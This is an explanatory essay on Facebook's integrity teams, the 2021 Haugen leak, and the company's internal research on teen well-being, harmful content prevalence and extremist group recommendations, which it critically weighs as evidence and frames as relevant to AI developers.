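# Facebook's Integrity Teams and Internal Harm Research Before the 2021 Facebook Files, and What They Suggest for AI Developers

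## Facebook's integrity teams and how their work became public

Facebook's integrity teams studied harmful content and behaviour on the company's platforms and tried to reduce it. Facebook set up most of them in the two years after the US presidential election of November 2016 and staffed them with engineers, data scientists and social scientists. Their research covered political division, false news, hate speech and, at Instagram, which Facebook owns, the well-being of teenagers. Much of it was unflattering, and Facebook published little of it. The public knows it mainly through Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. That September, the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series of articles based on those documents. Other news outlets followed in October with the Facebook Papers, the same month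 the company renamed itself Meta.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also pay staff to look for harm in products they plan to sell. What happened when Facebook's staff reported such harm is somewhat useful for understanding these developers, provided the reader knows where the evidence came from and who selected it.

### Attention and ranking

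Facebook is free to use and makes its money from advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer. Its main product is the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts on a user's home page. According to *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, an October 2021 Bloomberg News article based on Haugen's documents, the feed showed posts in chronological order until 2009. As the company gained users and sold more ads, it introduced algorithms that reordered the posts to keep people coming back.

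Facebook settled on a method called engagement-based ranking. Software uses past user behavior to estimate how likely a given user is to like, comment on or share each available post, and puts the posts with the highest combined estimates at the top. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), which was not under oath, Haugen counted likes, comments, reshares and forwarded messages as engagement. She also said Facebook had a commercial reason to recommend groups and pages that users had not asked for, because a feed of posts from family and friends alone would run out sooner, sessions would be shorter, and users would see fewer ads.

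A "haha" reaction may mean that a post is funny or that its medical advice is ridiculous, and Bloomberg News reported that Facebook's ranking algorithm could not tell the two apart. A disapproving comment or an angry-face emoji pushed a post up the feed. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reported that someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15. In 2018 Facebook adjusted the feed to raise a weighted engagement score that it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

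Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg News that it was wrong to suggest that the company encouraged bad content, and cited outside research that did not find the platform to be a significant driver of polarisation. Most critics made a narrower charge. Nick Couldry, writing for LSE, accepted that Facebook did not set out to make people angry or depressed, but argued that it had built its products to maximise the measurable engagement behind its advertising profits and had recklessly amplified existing divisions.

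### Who did the research

Some of Facebook's harm research began before it hired its integrity teams, which it did after the 2016 US election. Earlier that year, Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, presented findings on extremist groups in Germany. Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter who later worked with Haugen and wrote *Broken Code*, told Hendrix (2023) that many employees could hardly believe their platform was compatible with Donald Trump's victory. News then broke of Russian interference and of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political-analytics start-up that had improperly obtained Facebook data about tens of millions of people. An internal measure of whether users thought Facebook cared about them began to fall, and for a while, according to Horwitz, integrity work had a blank cheque. The new staff had data that no university could match. To test an idea, a data scientist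 could run an experiment on 50,000 people by sampling a tenth of a percent of the users in one country.

Common Ground, a task force drawn from several parts of the company, worked directly on polarisation through much of 2017 and 2018. It had the backing of Chris Cox, the chief product officer and a top deputy to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Horwitz and Seetharaman describe a fairly cautious remit. The group decided to work against the vilification of opponents, but not to police opinions or stop people from arguing. One idea was that if two members of a parenting group fell out over vaccination, the moderators could move the quarrel into a temporary subgroup. Another was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. In mid-2018 the team warned that its proposals might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth".

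The News Feed integrity team came to the same subject by accident. Its task was to fight fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts. While looking for ways to reduce the reach of these, the team found that a small group of hyperpartisan users accounted for a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour. Cox recruited Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, to lead the team from January 2017. Significant ranking changes needed approval from engineering managers and also had to pass policy review, where public policy, legal and communications staff could object.

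Samidh Chakrabarti founded and led Civic Integrity, the team that dealt with elections and political harm. His biography at Tech Policy Press says its job was to protect users from "societal-level harms", including around elections and humanitarian crises. The team grew out of the product team that built election-day reminders and voter resources. Bloomberg News dates its start to 2018, though Haugen says it began in the aftermath of the 2016 election. Zuckerberg agreed to the team but at first gave it no extra staff, a former employee told Bloomberg News, so a small group had to divide its time between voter tools and harmful political content. Axios carried a report before the 2018 midterm elections that Zuckerberg himself had assigned Chakrabarti to election security. By 2020 Chakrabarti was taking instructions from Guy Rosen, a vice president who Horwitz says was in effect the head of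 integrity. Every Thursday, members brought findings and half-finished projects to a launch review that lasted about two hours. According to The Information, the team had roughly 300 people in December 2020, when Facebook broke it up and moved them into a larger organisation under Rosen.

Instagram, which had its own management under Adam Mosseri, also had its own researchers, who studied how the app affected its users, especially teenagers. The index in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists research on teenagers' overall well-being, eating disorders and how often young people talk about mental health. It also lists studies of why teenagers' engagement was declining, so the company was researching both the welfare of young users and how to keep them.

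Together, these teams were a small part of what Facebook called safety work. In a company memo, Facebook said more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security. The integrity researchers had raised a different issue, since a company can employ many people to remove posts that break its rules without changing the ranking system that spreads the posts it allows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election. |
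| 2017 | Facebook creates the first integrity teams, and Common Ground begins work. |
| March 2018 | Facebook discloses that Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained user data. |
| September 2018 | Managers tell News Feed staff that priorities are shifting "away from societal good to individual value". |
| 2019 | Cox leaves the company. Haugen joins it. |
| 26 May 2020 | The Wall Street Journal reports that executives shelved the polarisation research. By then Common Ground has disbanded. |
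| December 2020 | A month after the presidential election, Facebook breaks up Civic Integrity. Haugen meets Horwitz. |
| 6 January 2021 | Trump's supporters storm the US Capitol. |
| May 2021 | Haugen leaves Facebook. |
| 13 September 2021 | The Journal begins the Facebook Files. |

Horwitz credits the Cambridge Analytica scandal with much of the integrity teams' hiring. But Eli Pariser, who ran a project on healthier online spaces and had spoken with Facebook officials about polarisation, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the scandal ended a period of sincere soul-searching, and that executives concluded the press would hate them whatever they did. The teams were therefore still growing when executives' interest had begun to cool.

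### How the documents came out

The first large disclosure was the article by Horwitz and Seetharaman in May 2020. They used interviews with people who had worked on the projects and internal documents, including a 2018 slide with the warning that Facebook's algorithms exploited "the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, gave them his account on the record. A spokeswoman responded that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today".

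A second kind of evidence comes from the notes departing employees wrote for their colleagues. In one note, included in Haugen's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, an employee described seeing promising interventions "prematurely stifled or severely constrained". These notes are first-hand accounts, but people who leave in frustration are more likely to write them than people who are content and stay.

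Haugen's copies are by far the largest source. She had joined Facebook to work on civic misinformation. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a public conversation in which she said she contacted Horwitz on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity. They first met on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to a column by Ben Smith of The New York Times that Deccan Herald reprinted. For some months, little came of their contact. She had a new boss and was working on counter-espionage, and she worried that someone was reading her messages. Then she moved to Puerto Rico and learned that Facebook did not let staff work from a US territory. She had about a month left at the company. Horwitz flew out, and she did much of her searching in the last three weeks.

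Facebook employees posted research and commented on one another's work on Workplace, an internal social network nearly identical to the public site. Haugen's lawyers said she browsed it and photographed her screen with her phone, because downloads or screenshots might have attracted attention. They also said that a large share of the staff had access to most of the material, perhaps all of it. Their account appears in a Washington Post article that Business Report ran as *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021).

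Horwitz puts his set of the leaked documents at more than 20,000 pages. Cameron and colleagues count over 1,300 documents. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, which received an anonymous copy in November 2021, counts some 800 documents in about 20,000 images, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*. Its lower document count means that it either received a smaller set or grouped the photographs differently.

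The copies then went several ways:

- The Journal had them first, without redactions.
- The SEC also received unredacted copies. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents Haugen, filed disclosures alleging "material misrepresentations and omissions" in Facebook's statements to investors, as Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, reported.
- Congress received a redacted version from her lawyers. Fortune (2021) adds that some documents went to the attorneys general of five states.
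- Seventeen more US news outlets, and a separate group in Europe, got redacted copies in October 2021, with the names of users and junior employees blacked out. They agreed to publish on 25 October, and the agreement broke down a few days early.

The public got access later. Gizmodo, a technology news site, began publishing documents in batches in April 2022, and Harvard opened a searchable archive in October 2023.

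Lawsuits are the remaining way Facebook's internal documents have become public. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must give the other relevant documents. In an early example, a British parliamentary committee released internal emails in December 2018 that an app maker had obtained by suing Facebook. The emails concerned access to user data, not harm research. Engadget's *Facebook defends policies following massive document dump* (2018) reported Facebook's reply that they lacked context. Plaintiffs who sued over harm to young users have since made much more internal material public.

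### Who chose the documents

Haugen could photograph only the documents she could open, so the collection is not a random sample. It favours research reports, proposals and comment threads over what executives said in meetings or private messages. It does include some material involving executives. Gizmodo's index lists a discussion of Zuckerberg's feedback on one set of measures, and Haugen found a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had prepared for him. Still, the collection is probably much better evidence of what researchers recommended than of why managers rejected their recommendations.

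Haugen's own interests also shaped which documents became public. She cared most about countries where Facebook was, for many people, the whole internet, and she has said that teenage mental health was the American story and not the main one. Horwitz could not ask her to take any particular document, but she told him that his questions helped her see "where the hunger was for information". Newsrooms then chose what to publish from the documents. Haugen felt that the Journal could have published more on countries where English is not the main language, which was one reason she shared the documents with more newsrooms. New America's *Meta's Missteps* notes that many details about how Facebook handled hate speech and false information remained unreported even then. Gizmodo's outside advisers held back some material that might help people evade Facebook's defences against trafficking or voter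 manipulation.

The documents also differ in how official they are. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook says WSJ allegations are 'mischaracterizations,' confer 'false motives'* (2021) lists research reports, online discussions among employees and drafts of presentations to senior management. A launch notice records something Facebook did, while a proposal records what one employee or team wanted, and a comment under it may reflect only a colleague's passing mood. Gizmodo's index lists these different kinds of documents together, including planned changes to the MSI metric for 2020, a proposal about the White House's Instagram account, and a post about whether Facebook was creating a big echo chamber and whether anyone cared.

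Facebook's main defence was that its critics were using its internal documents selectively. In September 2021, Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) that it was "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some ideas have downsides worse than the problem they would fix. In October, John Pinette, the vice president of communications, objected to conclusions drawn from a "curated selection out of millions of documents". He wrote, in a statement reproduced by Gruber (2021), that staff shared work in progress and that not every suggestion stood up to scrutiny.

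Both men disputed the interpretation of the documents but not their authenticity. Their objection is stronger against some uses of the documents than others. A leaked report is good evidence that a researcher reached a finding on a certain date and that colleagues could read it. However, even a large number of leaked reports cannot show what share of proposals executives rejected, because calculating that share also requires the proposals they accepted, which Facebook holds. Outsiders therefore cannot test Clegg's general denial either.

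Horwitz thinks the researchers wrote so freely because they never expected outsiders to read their work. One former employee told The Washington Post that by October 2021 Facebook had begun to limit which internal documents its staff could open.

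## What users said: surveys and interviews

The best-known documents that Haugen copied are studies in which Instagram's researchers asked young people how the app made them feel. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), part of the Facebook Files, described them on 14 September 2021. In 2019 and 2020 the researchers held focus groups, collected diaries and ran online surveys. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with Facebook's records of what those people had seen on the app. Little of this research was public before the article. In May 2021 Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the company's research that August, Facebook sent a six-page letter that included none of its own studies.

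Facebook released two of the slide decks, with its own annotations, on 29 September, and the Journal published six documents the same night, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*. Outsiders could then see how the researchers had worded their questions and whom they had asked, which matters a lot for interpreting the most quoted figures.

### "One in three teen girls"

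In November 2019 the researchers showed colleagues a slide headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure came from a survey of 22,410 teenage and adult Instagram users. Digital Wellbeing (2021), the website of the psychologist Paul Marsden, lists the survey countries as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States.

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describes how the survey worked. The researchers listed 22 "hard life moments", such as loneliness, family stress and trouble with body image. Each respondent saw six of these, chosen at random, and said whether they had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Those who said yes at least once then answered further questions about just one of the experiences they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better,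 a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact.

Among the girls who reached the questions on body image, about one in three said that Instagram had made things worse. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), gave the other answers two years later: 22% said better and 45.5% said no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries had answered. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on "one in three" would be at least seven percentage points either way, and the gap of about ten points between "worse" and "better" could be due to chance.

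A March 2020 presentation gave a more exact figure of 32% for teenage girls who reported that Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. The Journal quoted both slides, which probably report the same finding, though readers could easily take them for two. If 22% said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it had no impact, 32.5% remain. The new research in the March 2020 presentation also seems to have consisted only of interviews and diaries. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by a children's advocacy group, describes a focus group of 15 female users aged 13 to 21 with low body image or self-esteem, a five-day diary study of 10 users, and interviews with 7 of the diarists.

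Those interviews covered only about 25 people, so they cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest how the harm might come about. Participants said they took what they saw on Instagram for real life, although it followed celebrity standards. Browsing other people's profiles and the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the posts, then led them to more of the same. They saw celebrities more often than friends, but comparing themselves with friends affected them more. The researchers concluded that comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, where jokes and playful filters eased some of the pressure.

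The 32% applies only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. To get a share of all girls, one has to multiply it by the share who felt that way. Suppose, as an invented figure, that this was 40%:

0.40 × 0.32 = 0.128, or about 13% of all teenage girls on Instagram.

By the same calculation, about 9% of all girls would say that Instagram had made their body image better. The 40% figure is plausible, because in a larger Instagram survey in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said they felt bad about their appearance in general and 44% about their weight. Using those figures instead would put the share of all girls who would say Instagram had made their body image worse between 10% and 14%. These estimates leave out any effect on girls with no recent body image trouble, because the researchers did not ask them how Instagram had affected them.

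Wells and colleagues mentioned that the "one in three" slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues", though a hurried reader could miss this condition. Others have since omitted it, including Haidt and Rausch (2026) in *Social media is harming adolescents*.

### The teen mental health study

In October 2019, a month before the "one in three" slide, Instagram's researchers circulated the Teen Mental Health Deep Dive. They had held two-hour focus groups with 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles, and followed up with eight of them by video call. They had also surveyed 2,503 teenage Instagram users online, about half in the US and half in the UK.

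The focus groups produced one of the Journal's most striking quotations, that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression and that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups". However, most of the 40 participants were selected because they had reported problems such as low mood, loneliness or poor body image. The moderators also had instructions to ask how social media could make someone's mental health worse, according to their guide, which Facebook quoted in its annotated copy of the deck. The teenagers may still have brought up anxiety and depression before anyone asked, but the annotations do not show whether they did.

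In the online survey, respondents selected the feelings they had experienced in the past month from a list that ranged from loneliness to wanting to kill themselves. The researchers then asked whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram. According to the Journal, 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to the app. Facebook replied that only 16 respondents had done so, which it put at about 1% of everyone surveyed, though the figure is closer to 0.6%.

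Facebook is right that the published percentages were too high. The researchers had excluded everyone who had such feelings but said that none of them started on Instagram, and the company estimated that this alone roughly doubled the results. But a share of all teenagers is not comparable with the Journal's figures, which were shares of teenagers with suicidal thoughts. Halving the original figures would give perhaps 3% in the US and 6% or 7% in the UK, and even those are very rough because they are based on 16 people. The same exclusion probably inflated another result in the article, that more than 40% of users who felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram.

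Overall, the answers were more favourable than these figures suggest. Eight in ten American teenagers said Instagram made them feel better about themselves or made no difference. In the UK, about one in five said it made them feel worse. Teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say the app harmed them, which fits the idea that Instagram does the most harm to those who are already vulnerable. Facebook pointed out that the same teenagers were also less positive about other parts of their lives, so they may have judged everything more harshly. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

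### Appearance comparison in ten countries

Instagram's survey of appearance comparison, dated February 2021, avoids some of these problems. It covered 50,590 users in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, the UK and the US. The results for teenage girls do not depend on a small group who had first reported a problem. According to Fairplay:

- 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram, against 33% of all users.
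- 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, against 26% of all users.
- 34% said they felt a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect on Instagram, against 23% of all users.

The 37% figure is therefore better evidence of a widespread problem than the more famous "one in three", although it measures something milder, because a girl may often see posts that make her feel worse without having a lasting problem with her body image. Among all users, 23% said they often or always saw content that made them feel better about their bodies.

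In March and April 2020, the researchers also surveyed about 100,000 people in nine countries on social comparison and combined their answers with records of what they had viewed. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed reported more negative comparison. In Stories, the part of the app for short-lived and less polished posts, people who saw more celebrities reported less of it. These results are more useful to a product team than answers to a general question about Instagram, because they point to particular content the team could show less often. They are still correlations, because people partly choose whom they follow.

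Facebook did publish some work of this type. *Social Comparison and Facebook* (Burke, Cheng and de Gant, 2020) combined survey answers from 37,729 people in 18 countries with server records. Facebook referred readers to this paper in its annotations, but it covered only the Facebook platform, and the Instagram studies stayed internal.

### Facebook's reply

Raychoudhury published the company's main rebuttal on 26 September 2021, four days before a Senate hearing on the subject. She called it "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls. For 11 of the 12 problems on the disputed slide, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. Among girls who had felt sad in the past month, for example, 57% said better, 34% said no impact and 9% said worse. Body image was the exception, though two thirds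 of the girls with that problem still answered "better" or "no impact".

She also argued that the researchers had designed the work to find things to improve, so their slides emphasised the worst results. They had not set out to measure cause and effect, and they had written for colleagues who knew the work's limitations. Facebook went further in the annotations, calling the causal language in one headline "myopic". Two Facebook researchers whom the company made available to the Journal had already said that some of the samples were small and that it was unclear what caused some of the findings.

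Most of these corrections to the numbers are fair, but they do not support the more cheerful reading that Raychoudhury offered. The favourable answers came from the same survey, with the same unrepresentative respondents and sometimes equally small groups. Fewer than 200 people of any age answered the follow-up questions on suicide and self-injury. If the survey is too weak to show that Instagram harms girls with poor body image, it is also too weak to show that Instagram helps girls who are sad. According to one annotation, a slide's headline ignored the good results on loneliness, and such results "should not be over-interpreted, but they should not be ignored". That standard is sensible, and it applies equally to the bad results.

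The annotations also conflict with the researchers' own description of their work. Fairplay quotes the November 2019 deck as describing a study of the "reach, intensity, IG impact" of mental health issues. Two years later, Facebook wrote that, "contrary to the objectives stated" on the slide, the research was not designed to measure how common the problems were. The researchers may have overstated the aims of an exploratory survey, but Facebook considered the results good enough to act on. It credited internal research with prompting new resources for people with body image problems and a way to report content about eating disorders.

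### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar brought a different type of survey to public attention. He ran Facebook's work on user safety and support tools until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends had received repeated sexual advances on the app. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) said that the staff he rejoined had strong evidence of distress among young teenagers, while senior managers publicly quoted other data that made the problem look much smaller.

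The evidence from users included the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. Instagram's researchers ran it between 27 June and 8 July 2021, and more than 200,000 users responded, according to Haidt and Rausch. The internal report, Instagram (2024), became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit. The researchers asked each respondent about five kinds of bad experience, chosen at random from 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". The main results count only experiences from the past seven days.

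The results for users aged 13 to 15 came out piecemeal. Béjar gave some to the Senate in November 2023, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reported others from the same hearing. Rozen of Reuters and Claims Journal (2026) reported two more from a deposition of Mosseri.

| Experience in the past seven days | Share of users aged 13 to 15 | Source |
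|---|---|---|
| Saw someone bully another user | 28% | Haidt and Rausch |
| Saw discrimination over race, religion or another part of someone's identity | 26% | Washington Examiner |
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | More than 20% | Washington Examiner |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they did not want to see | Nearly 20% | Rozen |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% | Béjar |
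| Saw violent, bloody or disturbing images | 13% | Haidt and Rausch |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | About 8% | Claims Journal |

According to Instagram, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys of this age had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. In the same week, 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been targets of bullying. Across all ages, 93.8% of the unwanted sexual advances respondents reported came from strangers, and 68.6% happened in private messages.

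Some of the figures Béjar first gave executives were too high. In an email to Zuckerberg and other leaders on 5 October 2021, he cited early results in which 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted advances within a week. The researchers later revised this to 13%. His early figures for negative comparison (39.4%) and for being bullied (21.8%) are also well above the rates for either sex in the report that came out in court. Béjar argued that 13% was still shocking, and it is hard to disagree, since it means that about one in eight of the app's youngest permitted users reported unwanted advances in a single week.

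He also told the executives that 51% of users had a bad experience in any given week, that only 1% of those people reported it, and that Instagram took the content down after 2% of the reports. Out of 10,000 users, that means 5,100 people with a bad experience, 51 reports and one removal. The 51% probably comes from BEEF, where each respondent answered questions about five of 22 experiences and 51.6% had at least one of their five in the past week. But the 22 include too many ads, app crashes and posts that reach too few people. Taking down content would not solve those problems, so comparing 5,100 with one exaggerates how badly the reporting system worked. On the other hand, the share who had any of the 22 experiences must have been higher than 51.6%.

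### Why Facebook's own rates were so much lower

Béjar testified that when critics raised problems like these, the company usually answered with "prevalence," the share of content views that go to material the company bans. These rates are tiny. In March 2026, an Instagram data scientist told a New Mexico jury that banned content makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on the app (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*).

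A rate of 0.35% and a survey result of 13% or 20% can both be correct, because prevalence is a share of views and BEEF measured a share of people. Suppose a teenager sees 200 posts a week, an invented and fairly low number, and each has a 0.35% chance of breaking the rules. The chance of seeing at least one such post in the week is then

1 − 0.9965²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

So half of all teenagers could come across banned content every week even though more than 99% of views were harmless. The share would be lower if most of the banned content went to the same people. Prevalence alone cannot show how widely banned content is spread among users.

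The measures also define harm differently. Prevalence counts only content the company has banned, while BEEF recorded whatever respondents found unwanted or upsetting. Béjar wrote that during his earlier period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a remark about someone's weight may hurt only the person who knows what it refers to. A count of posts in the feed would also miss most unwanted sexual advances, since they usually came in private messages.

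Béjar objected mainly to companies using prevalence to answer parents who ask how likely a child is to have a bad experience. It is a poor measure of that risk, though a reasonable way to check how well a company enforces its rules. He wanted companies to survey teenagers regularly, publish the results and set goals for reducing the numbers. BEEF could have supported such goals. Its researchers planned to repeat it every half-year, and chose a sample large enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference between ordinary users and a comparison group who had not received the well-being team's recent changes.

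### What self-reports can support

Mosseri has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", and some outside psychologists agree about the Instagram studies. Marsden, writing at Digital Wellbeing, called them opinion polls that give no evidence of Instagram's actual impact on teenagers' mental health. He thought algorithmically promoted content might well have effects, but that peer-reviewed research suggested they were small, some good and some bad. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, covers the 19 studies of health and well-being in Haugen's documents. It cites research from Oxford and three other institutions that found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health.

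How much this criticism matters depends on what the researchers asked. A girl can usually remember whether a stranger propositioned her last week, although people differ on what counts as an advance. She can also say whether a post made her feel worse about her body. She would find it much harder to judge whether her body image would be better if she had never used Instagram, because she can't observe that alternative. The "one in three" question required that kind of judgement, while most BEEF questions were about events. Mosseri also often cited studies in which people misjudged how much time they spent on social media. Those studies support using the company's own records to measure time spent, but they give little reason to doubt someone who reports receiving a sexual message.

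Haidt and Rausch, who want age limits on social media, make the strongest case for taking self-reports seriously. They treat young people's answers as the testimony of victims and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, whether harm is more likely than not. They also argue that a product is unsafe if it harms a substantial minority, even when most users report a benefit or no effect, as they say many teenagers would about alcohol. They say openly that they are making the case against social media. The trial comparison works better for bullying and sexual advances, where the victim knows what happened, than for depression that develops over months and may have several causes.

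Issuing a warning or running a follow-up study requires less certainty than concluding that Instagram causes depression. The Journal reported that about 22 million American teenagers logged in to Instagram each day. If half were girls, and if the invented example above were roughly right, about 1.4 million of them would say the app had made their body image worse. Even a small, imperfect survey with that result would give a company good reason to run a better one and to let outside scientists examine the data. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has long argued that social media harms some young people, told Wells and colleagues that Facebook should have been more open about what it had found. Andrew Przybylski, who led the Oxford studies that Facebook's executives liked to cite, was on the other side of the debate but reached a similar conclusion. He said scientists could not study Instagram's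 "active ingredient" because the companies kept the data to themselves.

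## What the platform's own data and test accounts showed

Facebook's servers logged which groups people joined and how they got there, which posts they saw, and which posts the company took down. Integrity staff used these logs, which did not depend on anyone's memory, to study how extremist groups grew and how well the company enforced its rules. A few researchers also opened accounts for invented people and recorded what Facebook recommended to them.

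### How people came to join extremist groups

In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large political groups in Germany, according to Horwitz and Seetharaman. Most were private or secret, so outsiders could not see what members were reading. Lee also found that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

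The 64% figure is good evidence of how people came to join extremist groups, but it would be more informative alongside the same figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, then Facebook was promoting groups in general, and extremist ones grew along with the rest. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people would have found the same groups through a search or a friend.

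Facebook's *Identifying pathways to harmful groups about nudity* (2021), a later internal study, came closer to answering that, though for a different kind of group. It describes a search for "gateway groups", which people tended to join shortly before joining harmful ones. The researchers trained a model to estimate, from the groups a user had already joined, the chance that the user would later join a harmful group. If that estimate jumped for several users after they joined the same group, the researchers labelled that group a gateway.

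Groups You Should Join led to about 1.2 million confirmed joins to the harmful groups, more than five times as many as search. But the researchers also compared gateway-group members who had seen these recommendations with members who had not. Of those who had, 10.77% went on to join a "non-recommendable" group, meaning one that Facebook had decided it should not suggest to anyone. Of those who had not, 8.78% did so anyway. If the two sets of people were otherwise alike, then

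8.78 ÷ 10.77 ≈ 0.82,

so about four in five of the people who saw the recommendations and joined such a group would have joined one without them. The researchers do not seem to have assigned people to the two sets at random, and heavy users may both see more recommendations and join more groups. In that case the true effect was even smaller. For a separate feature that suggested people to invite, they did have a proper control group, and it made no visible difference.

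These results may not apply to German extremists in 2016, but they show that a large share of joins can come through recommendations even when recommendations cause a much smaller share.

Some employees thought Facebook was responsible for its recommendations whether or not they changed which groups people joined. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes at length a 2020 post in which one employee argued that Facebook was "most active" where it suggested groups, pages and videos that users had not chosen to follow. This is a good reason not to recommend an extremist group to anyone, even if most of its members would have found it by themselves. The argument does not help to estimate how much smaller the group would have been without recommendations.

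Facebook declined to tell Horwitz and Seetharaman what it had done about Lee's findings. After their article appeared, the company said it had fixed the recommendation problems, according to *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021).

### A small number of very active accounts

Lee had also noticed that a minority of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on the German groups. The News Feed integrity team later found a similar pattern in the main feed. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that accounts with very high engagement were far more partisan on average than normal users and more likely to behave suspiciously. Some were on the platform up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The team proposed Sparing Sharing, which would have limited hyperactive users' extra influence on the ranking by reducing the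 spread of content they favoured.

In the US, the researchers found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. As a result, even a measure with no political aim, such as showing fewer clickbait headlines, reduced the reach of conservative material more than liberal material.

This kind of concentration is easy to measure from logs because it only requires counting actions per account. Logs are less useful for identifying who is behind an account, and they do not show whether the extra partisan posts changed the minds of the people who saw them. Some problems also involved many accounts. According to a document in Haugen's complaints, quoted by CNN (2021), 277,000 pages had administrators who had posted misinformation at least twice in 67 days. Facebook already classed 11,000 of those pages, or about 4%, as repeat offenders.

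### The largest political groups in the United States

In 2019 Facebook redesigned its app around groups, which Zuckerberg called the new "heart of the app". In August 2020 its data scientists gave executives a presentation on the biggest American "civic" groups, which focus on politics and related issues. Horwitz reported that about 70% of the 100 most active were unsuitable to recommend to users because of problems such as hate, misinformation, bullying and harassment. Posts in the top ten groups had 93 million views in seven days.

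The presentation also described a group with 58,000 members and "enthusiastic calls for violence every day". Another group was run by "financially motivated Albanians" posing as Trump fans, who sent a million views a day to false news stories and other provocative content. Administrators taught members to word offensive posts so that Facebook's filters would miss them, and threatened to ban anyone who reported a post. Most of the groups were on the right, although "Suburban Housewives Against Trump" also ranked near the top.

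The researchers had picked the most active groups, so the 70% figure does not apply to political groups in general. The 93 million views include views of harmless posts as well as vile ones, and one person can account for many views. But the largest groups were the right ones to study for deciding what to recommend. The researchers wrote that Facebook's existing integrity systems "aren't addressing these issues" and asked for measures to slow the groups' growth.

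Before the November election, Facebook banned some of the worst groups and temporarily stopped recommending civic groups. It also stopped showing non-members previews of a group's posts, capped daily invitations, and froze comment threads that kept setting off its filters for hate and violence. These limits did not stop the first "Stop the Steal" group. In a week when millions of people were angry about the election result, it gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without help from the recommendation algorithms.

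Facebook also failed to fully apply its own limit on recommending political groups. Zuckerberg told Congress under oath in October 2020 that the company had stopped these recommendations, and a company blog post repeated this on 11 January 2021. Eight days later, The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reported that they had continued.

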